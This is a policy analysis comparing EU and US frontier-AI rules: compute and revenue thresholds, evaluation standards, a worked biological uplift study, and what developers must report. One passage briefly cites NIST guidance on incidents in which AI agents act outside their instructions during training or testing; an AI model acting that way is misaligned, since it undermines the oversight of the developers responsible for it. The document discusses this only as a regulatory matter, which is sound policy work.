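The differences are easiest to see with three hypothetical companies, all of which offer their models in both the EU and the United States.

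The leading laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory earned $15 billion last year. Over the past 36 months, it earned $25 billion and spent $40 billion on AI development. The laboratory without revenue has spent $3 billion on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and is offering it as a free preview of a future product. The small-model maker has trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. The company earned $80 million and spent $150 million over the same 36 months.

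| Rules | Leading laboratory | Laboratory without revenue | Small-model maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Upper-tier duties | Upper-tier duties | Ordinary GPAI duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | All duties | Transparency and incident reports, but no safety framework | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large: all duties | Frontier developer: transparency and incident reports | No duties |

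The difference between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 operations hardly matters for the leading laboratory, because its training compute is far above both. The difference in the risks covered would affect it more, since it would have to study manipulation for the AI Office but not for the American authorities.

The laboratory without revenue would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not need a safety framework, because a developer counts as "large" only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. It could spend another $10 billion and stay in the lowest tier. If its revenue rose above $50 million, it would become a large developer at the next monthly calculation and would normally have 90 days to publish a framework. It would need independent verification only once it had earned more than $5 billion over 36 months.

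The American rules would apply to a laboratory sooner than the EU's in one respect. They define a frontier developer by its training of a model, whereas the EU's main duties depend on placing a model on the European market. A laboratory that trained a frontier model but did not release it or offer a product based on it might be a frontier developer in California and have no duties in the EU.

Newsom had companies like the small-model maker in mind when he vetoed SB 1047 and warned that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Recent evidence partly supports his concern. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This shows that dangerous skills can spread quickly beyond the leading developers, though it doesn't show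 that GLM-5.3 fell below either compute threshold. If the Commission designated the small-model maker's product because of its hacking ability, the company would also have to assess the EU's other systemic risks, including manipulation.

### Ways to bring the coverage closer

**Congress could lower the federal compute threshold to 10^25.** Companies that already meet the upper-tier duties in Europe would have little extra testing to do, and American officials could obtain information on models between 10^25 and 10^26. But the change would not alter the result for any of the three hypothetical developers, because two are already above 10^26 and the third is below 10^25. The lower threshold would also cover a growing number of models well behind the frontier, including some from companies that sell only in the United States and have never done the work that EU rules require.

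The EU may also raise its threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The AI Act lets the Commission update the figure but has no formula for doing so automatically. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the EU and U.S. compute thresholds would match without any change in American law. For the laboratory without revenue, it would matter more if Congress changed the company-size tests. If the FRONTIER Act required either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, the laboratory would already count as large.

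As drafted, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make later corrections harder. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post named in the bill, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The restriction protects companies from an agency expanding its own authority, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

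**Adding a power to designate models** is the only option here that could reach the small-model maker without also covering hundreds of harmless models of the same size. It could also respond to abilities a model gains from tools or from extra compute when it runs. But officials would have to find such models and test them well, and companies would be less sure in advance whether the rules applied to them. An administration could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. Published criteria and a quick appeal would reduce that danger. The EU's six-month wait for a reassessment seems long for a small company.

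According to CSIS, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The state could have regulated those developers only after passing another law, which would have left the final decision to elected legislators but delayed regulation by months or years.

Other states have tried to cover small models with fixed rules instead. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute cost at least $5 million. Legislators later dropped the provision. CSIS notes that a rule tied to distillation could miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

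**The United States could match only the shared risks.** It would align its definitions for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave manipulation and fundamental rights to the EU. A developer could then use much of one assessment for both governments, and Congress would not have to decide when a model's political persuasion becomes harmful. But American officials would get no information about manipulation from these rules, even if a developer had already studied it for the AI Office. Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the 50-casualty and $1 billion figures. If it did, the two governments could still disagree about whether a particular model posed one of the shared risks.

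## Technical standards for testing and managing risk

Even if U.S. and EU rules cover the same model and the same risk, a developer can reuse a test only if both governments accept how it ran the test. Governments often leave decisions about acceptable testing methods to technical standards.

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a plug, auditing a factory or measuring what an AI model can do. Standards bodies, most of them private, publish standards after their experts reach a consensus. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

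The AI Act legally requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models in line with the state of the art, and a standard could give them one accepted way to do so. The Code of Practice serves a similar purpose, but independent experts wrote it for this one law and no standards body voted on it. A benchmark is only a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 questions on virology. A standard for evaluation would cover how to choose a benchmark, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and how to report the uncertainty in the score.

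### How a European standard gains legal force

The European Commission set out the procedure for developing standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it sent its request to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and amended it in 2025. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the Act, but they do not vote or draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a public enquiry and a formal vote follow before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

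A published standard has no legal force until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the standard meets the Act's requirements and that its tests are clear and reproducible. Once it is cited, authorities must presume that a provider following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. For example, if the maker of a hiring tool followed a cited standard on data quality, a regulator who thought the data was poor would have to prove it. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

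The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk AI systems. The Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the Act when it replied to the Ombudsman's September 2025 inquiry. Standards for GPAI models are further off. Article 40 of the Act allows them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission has chosen to try out the Code first, and that companies may have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

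For now, a U.S. government that wanted to match European standards for frontier models could match only the Code. Under its safety chapter, developers choose their own tests, but their evaluations must have internal validity (the test measured what it was supposed to measure), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (another team could get the same result).

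Commitment 8 of the Code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, provides a legal analysis of this commitment and a detailed checklist. Such guidance is likely to supply most of the missing detail for some years, and it comes out much faster than standards do.

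### The American approach

The federal government prefers voluntary standards written largely by industry. Much of the AI legislation proposed in the two Congresses up to mid-2025 emphasised voluntary guidelines and best practices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NIST publishes guidance, runs tests and helps industry write standards, but it is not a regulator, and a developer that follows its advice gains no legal presumption of compliance.

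CAISI does most of this work for advanced AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. It credits a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

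Its main text on testing is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores (NIST's *New Report*). The newest draft, released on 24 November 2026, covers uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do, and is open for public comment until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

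CAISI also tests models, sometimes before release under agreements with developers. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said that CAISI uses automated tests to measure general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, and coordinates other agencies in assessing whether a model has dangerous cyber, chemical or biological capabilities. The recent work NIST lists includes evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute.

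### What American and European officials already share

In a 2024 RAND report, Smith and colleagues proposed that NIST work with the AI Office and other foreign bodies to harmonise testing practices. They considered the UK's institute a natural partner and hoped that Singapore and Japan would join, so that developers could operate easily across several markets. The executive order they relied on has since been revoked, but something close to their proposal has happened anyway.

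The clearest result is *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the EU, the UK, Singapore and Japan. CAISI, under its earlier name, founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2 and cites the Code's requirements on validity and reproducibility, so an evaluator can already find American and European expectations in one document.

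It covers only automated tests that others have already designed, and it mostly concerns capabilities. It leaves out what a regulator would need most for a frontier model: adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of human uplift, and the interpretation of results. Tests of agents matter more every year as developers release models that work alone for hours, and researchers at Princeton raised the reliability of agents with NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The network may cover some of these areas later.

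The two sides also want different things from the network. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will use the discussions to advocate for U.S. interests. These differences need not prevent agreement on how to calculate a margin of error, but they could make it harder to agree on methods that affect which models look dangerous.

### One biological test for two regulators

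A joint test protocol would let one evaluation serve both U.S. and EU regulators. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone with an undergraduate degree in biology plan the production of a pathogen. It recruits 200 such people and gives them an equivalent task with a harmless organism. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. Of the 100 people without the model, 18 produce a workable plan, compared with 30 of the 100 who had it.

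The measured uplift is 12 percentage points. With groups this small, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 24 points. An official who asked whether the model helps at all would probably conclude that it does. One who asked whether it helps by at least 10 points could not tell. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 participants, and recruiting that many qualified people for every major release would be slow and expensive. The regulators would therefore have to agree on how much uncertainty they can live with before the study starts.

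They would also have to agree on the comparison group. The FRONTIER Act counts only help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available. An American official might therefore want the comparison group to use the internet and older models that anyone can download. If 25 people in that group succeeded, the uplift would shrink to 5 points. The AI Office might prefer the comparison with the internet alone, because it shows the whole effect of using AI. The developer could satisfy both by running three groups, which would require another 100 participants.

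Which version of the model is tested matters just as much. Testing a version with all its safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could do, while testing a version trained not to refuse shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. The developer also has to try hard to get the model's best performance. The International Network warns that evaluators who don't can badly underestimate what a model can do. Developers have an incentive not to try hard, so the protocol would need to specify a minimum effort.

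The remaining points are easier to settle:

- The task has to resemble the real one closely enough for the result to carry over. A written plan may say little about whether its author could do the laboratory work.
- The developer fixes the scoring rules in advance. If an AI model does the grading, human experts check a representative sample of its grades.
- Both regulators can see the underlying data and accept whoever ran the study.
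- The result expires when the developer changes the model substantially, for instance by giving it new tools.

Each government could still apply its own law to the same 12 points.

NIST's draft on uplift is the obvious place to start, since the comment period is still open and the network has not yet covered the subject. The AI Office could comment on the draft, or NIST and the AI Office could take a common protocol to the network. They would risk settling on a poor method too early. If two large markets required the same weak test, developers would have little reason to build a better one, and a mistake in the test would mislead both regulators. A fixed review date, perhaps a year away, would limit the damage, as would allowing developers to use another method if they can show that it is at least as good.

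### Tests that governments keep secret

A cyber test could follow much the same protocol, but the United States has already chosen to keep its framework for such tests secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

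Some secrecy makes tests better, because public questions tend to end up in training data, which inflates later models' scores. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's own evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data. Publishing a test may also be dangerous if it contains working attacks or shows which weapons worry a government most.

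The AI Office cannot judge whether a test is valid without seeing it. If an American agency told the Office only that a model had passed, the Office would have to take the agency's word, and the developer would still need other evidence for Europe.

The two governments could publish the test method and keep only the test items private, with each holding a copy. For classified tests, CAISI could run both the secret test and an open one on the same ten models and publish how closely the rankings agree. If they agreed closely, the AI Office could rely on the open test without seeing the secret one. This would work less well for new kinds of attack, where only the secret test might detect the danger. The U.S. government would probably keep running some tests that no foreign regulator sees, and developers would have to undergo those separately.

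### A table matching NIST guidance to the Code

A cheaper option is for NIST to publish a table showing which parts of its guidance correspond to which measures in the Code. NIST calls such tables crosswalks and has made several for its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guidance it issued in 2023. The EU uses something similar. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the AI Act, an annex will match the Act's requirements to the clauses of the standard. A few rows of a NIST table might look like this:

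| Code of Practice | Closest NIST guidance | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | AI 800-2 draft on automated benchmarks | Good for benchmarks, partial for other tests |
| Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's capabilities | AI 800-2 draft, under "performance optimisation" | Similar idea under another name |
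| Commitment 8: providers allocate four risk responsibilities | AI Risk Management Framework: document clear roles for managing risk | Partial, because NIST doesn't prescribe the four |

A developer could use the table to write one set of internal procedures and see what else it needs for Europe. NIST could produce the table in months without a new law. The table would also show differences in vocabulary, which are growing. NIST's latest documents refer to "super intelligence" where the EU refers to GPAI models.

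The table would have little legal value if NIST published it alone. A company could not show the AI Office that it had followed the Code by citing an American agency's view that the two texts were similar. A table published jointly with the Office would be more useful, and the Office would risk little by helping, since it could mark a match as partial wherever it had doubts. Either version would need updating whenever NIST or the EU revised a text.

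### Shaping international standards that Europe may adopt

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards, including on AI. Americans take part through the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Under an agreement between ISO and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full as a European one, and the European Commission says European standards are based on international ones where possible. American experts could therefore help write a standard that later gains legal force in the EU.

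International standards don't always meet the AI Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The European Commission considered it for the Act's rules on quality management and found it unsuitable, because the two differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice usually means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk very well under ISO/IEC 42001 and still harm people. CEN and CENELEC are now writing a separate standard.

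Measurement standards should be easier for the U.S. and EU to share than management standards, because the method for calculating the uncertainty in a test score does not depend on how a legislature defines risk. American negotiators would probably gain more from an ISO standard on evaluating models than from another one on managing an AI company.

The larger problem is time. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026), while the independent experts finished the Code in about one. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average to four years, partly by using more specifications from outside the European system and by letting companies rely on interim documents. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the reforms. They could give a good American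 specification a quicker way into EU law, though that does not seem to be their purpose. The Commission's Stéphane Séjourné said that Europe must set the rules, "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere".

The slow procedure is meant to make standards more legitimate by letting more people object before they take effect. Whether it does so for AI is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The European Commission replied that, in a survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on JTC 21, but admitted that it holds no official figures and that the membership list doesn't show employers. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal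 one another's affiliations without consent when they use unofficial information from meetings. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The EU pays some groups to take part in standards work. Each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for work across all industries, not only AI. NIST's procedure is quicker and more open in one respect, because anyone can read a draft and comment on it, but nobody outside the agency gets a vote. NIST's procedure seems better for tests that may be out of date in a year. The slower procedure makes more sense for things that change little, such as definitions, statistics and reporting formats.

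### A statute that refers to international practice

Congress could leave the details to standards and require developers to use them. Under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to write safety frameworks that incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. They would also have to meet minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write. California's SB 53 is looser, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards without specifying which ones.

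Such a clause lets the law keep up with practice without another vote in Congress. It could also bring the Code into American law indirectly, since nearly every large American developer has signed the safety chapter and probably no other text on the subject is as widely accepted. A developer could then base its American framework on the one it already has for Europe.

"Widely accepted" is vague, yet a developer that violated section 4 could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. NIST's guidance and the Code may conflict, and the clause gives no rule for choosing between them. A developer might also pick the weakest text that has enough supporters to seem widely accepted.

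The Under Secretary could fix much of this by publishing a list of documents that satisfy the clause, for particular topics and for a limited time. If the list included the Code's safety chapter, American developers would have something close to Europe's presumption of compliance. The list would also show which European practices the U.S. government had accepted, and the government could drop any that changed for the worse. But the list would depend on who held the post, and an administration hostile to the AI Act could leave the Code off.

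### An industry body on the model of the electricity grid

After the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for electricity grid operators but let the industry write them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can ask for new ones. They cover subjects from cybersecurity to geomagnetic storms.

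Christopher Covino, a policy adviser, proposed the same arrangement for AI in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could grow into the standards body. He argued that Congress was unlikely to create a traditional regulator and that developers might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. The developers also have most of the expertise, and an industry body could revise a test as soon as its members found it no longer worked.

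An American industry body might also make alignment with Europe easier. NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada, so there is a precedent for one organisation serving more than one government. Most of the developers in an AI body would be companies that have signed the Code, and they would save money by writing standards that satisfied both the U.S. and the EU. The Commission would still have to decide whether to accept those standards, and after the complaints about JTC 21, it would find it awkward to accept rules that the largest American companies had written for themselves.

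Covino expects objections about self-policing, capture and lax standards, and answers that Congress should provide strong oversight and a role for civil society. This is harder to do for AI than for the grid. Grid operators share one network, where a failure at one can black out the rest, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. AI developers are rivals, so a standard that delayed everyone's releases might suit a company that was behind, and one that required very expensive tests might suit the largest. There are also so few developers that two or three could control the standards body.

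The federal overseer would need enough expertise to recognise a weak standard. CAISI has some of that expertise, but it has no power to approve or reject standards, and it works closely with the companies it would be overseeing. Covino notes that the grid's system took decades to develop. Congress could shorten that process by letting the overseer impose a temporary standard, perhaps taken from the Code, whenever the industry missed a deadline. Otherwise, developers could avoid a rule for years by failing to agree on it.

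## What developers report to governments, customers and the public

Developers have usually written down most of what they know about a model's risks by the time they release it. The EU and the American states differ more over who can read those documents than over what they contain. In the EU, developers give most of the detail to the AI Office, which does not publish it. California requires developers to publish a shorter account and collects very little in confidence. The AI Act gives companies that build products on someone else's model a right to documentation, but the main American texts give them no such right.

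All of these reports are routine, so the developer owes them even when nothing has gone wrong. Incident reports follow separate rules.

### What regulators receive

Providers keep a model's technical documentation themselves and hand it over only if the AI Office asks, so the Office may never see it. *Annex XI*, the Act's list of what the documentation contains, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes the main design choices and the reasons for them, the source and amount of the training data, the compute and time that training took, and the model's energy consumption. Upper-tier providers also include their evaluation results and describe their adversarial testing. According to the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, also reproduced by the Institute, each request for the documentation must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the Office strictly needs.

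Signatories with upper-tier models send two other documents without being asked. One is the safety framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires it to forecast when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. Neither California's SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires such a forecast.

The other is the model report, which usually covers a single model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another copy of the Code, sets out the report's contents. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did to get its score. The developer also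 outlines its plans for the model's development over the next six months.

If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, but it must provide its justification without delay. It then updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

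American regulators receive much less. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to make only one routine confidential filing, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They must file it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators first planned to make these assessments public and later moved them to a confidential filing.

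The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the same quarterly summary at the federal level, but developers could follow a different schedule only if the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security agreed. A developer that redacted a published document would also have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Federal officials would therefore see complete safety frameworks, but nothing as detailed as an EU model report.

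American rules can inform officials about the risks of internal use earlier than the EU's do. Suppose a large developer starts using a new model in-house in January and releases it in September. The AI Office should know by January that the model exists, because the developer must notify the Commission when training crosses 10^25 FLOP. But the model report might not arrive until September. California could have a risk summary by April and another by July. If Congress copied the EU's reports and dropped the quarterly summaries, American officials would learn about some risks later than Californian officials do now.

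### What customers receive

Suppose a company in Munich and a company in Ohio both use the same American model to build software that drafts hospital discharge letters. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the Munich company must receive:

- the tasks the model is intended for and the rules on acceptable use;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs;
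- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

A developer that has signed the Transparency chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must normally respond within 14 days when a company building on its model asks for more information that it needs to understand the model's limits or comply with the EU AI Act.

The Ohio company gets only the information that its contract and the developer's website provide. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not require developers to document a model for customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York does not treat companies that only build on other developers' models as frontier developers, so the law's duties do not apply to them. These companies can read the developer's public transparency report. In California,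 that report covers languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not where the training data came from. The Ohio company could learn from the report that the model supports Spanish, but not whether the developer trained it on any Spanish medical text.

Smith and colleagues suggested requiring developers to give American customers the same documentation as European ones. This would take less extra work than most options, because the developer has already written the documents. It would also inform people who know what the product is for and might notice that the model doesn't suit it. American companies that sell their own products in Europe can probably ask for the documents already, so companies that sell only in the United States would gain the most.

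The benefit may still be modest. Part of the EU documentation exists to help customers meet their own duties under the AI Act, and customers that sell only in the United States don't have those duties. Large customers can also often negotiate for the information they need.

Protecting trade secrets is a bigger problem, because a popular model has thousands of business customers and a document they can all read won't stay confidential for long. The European Commission's text of Article 53 protects trade secrets, but Annex XII includes the number of parameters in the minimum information developers must provide. A developer that treats that number as secret could argue that it may leave it out. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring information on data, limits and integration, but not architecture or parameter counts, which few customers need.

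### What the public can read

The public can already read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California requires, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar ones. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's law, with a few important differences.

The EU gives the public a weaker claim to this information. Signatories of the Code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a model report if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. People in the EU may therefore learn more about how an American developer manages catastrophic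 risk from what California law requires it to publish than from what the EU requires.

The AI Act requires a public summary of training data. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not, although a separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post one.

Publication lets researchers, journalists and rival companies check a developer's account, and it costs the government little. But developers write public documents cautiously and can redact them. The AI Office sees far more, but it needs enough staff to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Ten companies with two leading models each could file 40 updated model reports a year. In July 2025 the same experts recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. CAISI would have a similar amount to read if Congress required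 developers to send it the same reports, so a filing requirement without money for staff would achieve little.

### One report for two governments

The table compares the EU model report with the transparency report the FRONTIER Act would require. The system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives its model before a conversation starts.

| Subject | EU model report | FRONTIER Act transparency report | Could one text serve both? |
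|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, versions | Release date, languages, types of output | Partly |
| Its use | Actual and expected uses, the principles it should follow, system prompt | Intended uses, general restrictions | Mostly |
| Risk assessments | All relevant test results, with methods, scoring and random samples | Each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results | Yes, for risks that both cover |
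| Outside evaluators | Their reports, and why the developer chose them or used none | How far third parties took part | Yes |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures | Other steps taken under the safety framework | Yes, after redaction |
| Decision to release | Detailed justification, and what would undermine it | No field | EU only |
| Future plans | Development over the next six months, new techniques that change the risks | No field | EU only |
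| Contact | No field | A way for individuals to reach the developer | U.S. only |

The EU and American reports overlap most in their risk assessments, which are also the most expensive part to produce. A developer could write up its tests once, in full, for the EU and draw the American report from that text. It could not draw the EU report from the American one, which has no place for the developer's reasons for going ahead.

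Smaller developers might leave the American risk fields nearly empty, because the bill refers to assessments conducted under a developer's safety framework, and only large developers would need one.

The two reports would also need updating at different times. Under the bill, a developer publishes a new report when it substantially modifies a model, for instance by releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. An EU report may need an update even if the developer has changed nothing, for example because a similar model from another company has caused a serious incident or researchers have found a much better test.

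**A common template** could put the shared fields in a public system card and the rest in a confidential annex for the AI Office. Existing rules already allow most of this. A system card is the technical document that many developers publish with a new model, and California accepts it as a transparency report if it contains the required fields. The Code lets developers give the AI Office access to a model report through a public link and refer to information they have already supplied. METR's example framework, which draws on both the Code and SB 53, has sections on the contents and updating of model reports and could serve as a starting point.

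CAISI and the AI Office could make the template more useful by agreeing on the order and names of the fields. The FRONTIER Act would require part of the transparency report to be machine-readable and would let the Under Secretary set formats, so the Under Secretary could adopt the shared fields without another vote in Congress. This would mostly save developers work on drafting and legal review, since they have to run the tests anyway. Templates can also encourage developers to paste in last year's answers. The random samples partly guard against this because they have to come from tests of the model in question.

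### Sending Washington a copy of the EU reports

The duplicate-filing rule that Smith and colleagues suggested would give American officials the justifications, random samples and six-month plans, none of which they have a right to see now. Officials would also receive reports on models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the main American laws don't cover.

If the U.S. government received copies of the technical documentation that developers give the EU's AI Office, the EU would control what Washington saw. The Office gets this documentation only on request, so the U.S. government would receive only the parts the Office had asked for. The copies would also reveal what the Office was looking into, which might make the Office more reluctant to ask for documentation.

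The model report comes from the voluntary Code, not the Act. Meta, which has not signed the Code, can show compliance in other ways and might have no such report to copy. Signatories only have to give the AI Office "access" to their reports, which they can do through a secure channel. A U.S. law that covered only documents a developer "sends" to the EU might miss the most important ones.

The Code forbids redactions in a model report unless national security laws that apply to the developer require them. If American law barred a developer from telling the AI Office about a weapons test, the EU report would omit that test. An exact copy sent to the U.S. government would therefore also lack the information that American law had protected. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to send the U.S. government a version without those redactions.

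Under duplicate filing, the U.S. government would get copies of developers' EU reports, so it would miss models kept out of Europe and receive some reports late. If a model reached American customers in January and European ones in June, the government might wait five months for its copy. Developers could instead be required to report every covered model to CAISI when it is first released anywhere, using their EU report if they have one. This matching duty seems the better design, since American officials would have their own right to the information even if they relied on the EU for the format.

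The effect on candour is harder to predict. A useful model report describes weaknesses, including the limits of the developer's safeguards and the conditions under which the developer would no longer consider the model safe. Developers may write those passages more vaguely if they know a second government will read them, especially one that could restrict their models or whose leaders they have quarrelled with. That would make the reports less useful to the AI Office as well.

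However, signatories already write for an EU regulator that can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Smith and colleagues. Sending copies to the U.S. government would probably add less pressure than reporting to the regulator did. Congress could reduce that added pressure by barring the government from using the copies to penalise a developer, except for false statements. But officials might then learn of a serious failing and be unable to act on the report alone.

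The AI Office could also share the reports itself under Article 78, which would spare developers another filing. In their July 2025 statement, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, because it would hold information that no one else had.

### A separate report on national security

Smith and colleagues also considered keeping the separate American report that President Biden's 2023 order required for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Congress would now have to restore that report, unless a president used the Defense Production Act again.

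A U.S. report limited to national security could include information that the EU has no reason to collect, such as classified test results or attempts by a particular foreign government to steal a model's weights. It would cover models that never go on sale in Europe, and it would leave manipulation and fundamental rights to the EU. But the developer would have to write another document, and its fields could diverge from the EU's over time.

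Another weakness of the old order was that it required developers to report the tests they had run but did not require them to run any. A company that had never tested its model for biological risks therefore had nothing to report on them. A new version should at least require developers to list the national-security risks they have not tested for.

The national-security report would work best as a short supplement to the EU model report. CAISI would receive both. The model report would describe the model and its risks in general, and the supplement would cover internal models, classified results and anything the developer had withheld from the EU. The quarterly summaries in the FRONTIER Act could already include some of this.

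### Trade secrets and public records

A model report can contain a lot of information valuable to competitors, including training methods, new architectures and plans for the next model, so developers reasonably worry about who will read it. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) accepts that publication can lead to reverse engineering and competitive harm, but argues that confidential disclosure to a regulator is different because only particular authorities see the information and the law requires them to protect it. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to redact a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold the full version from officials.

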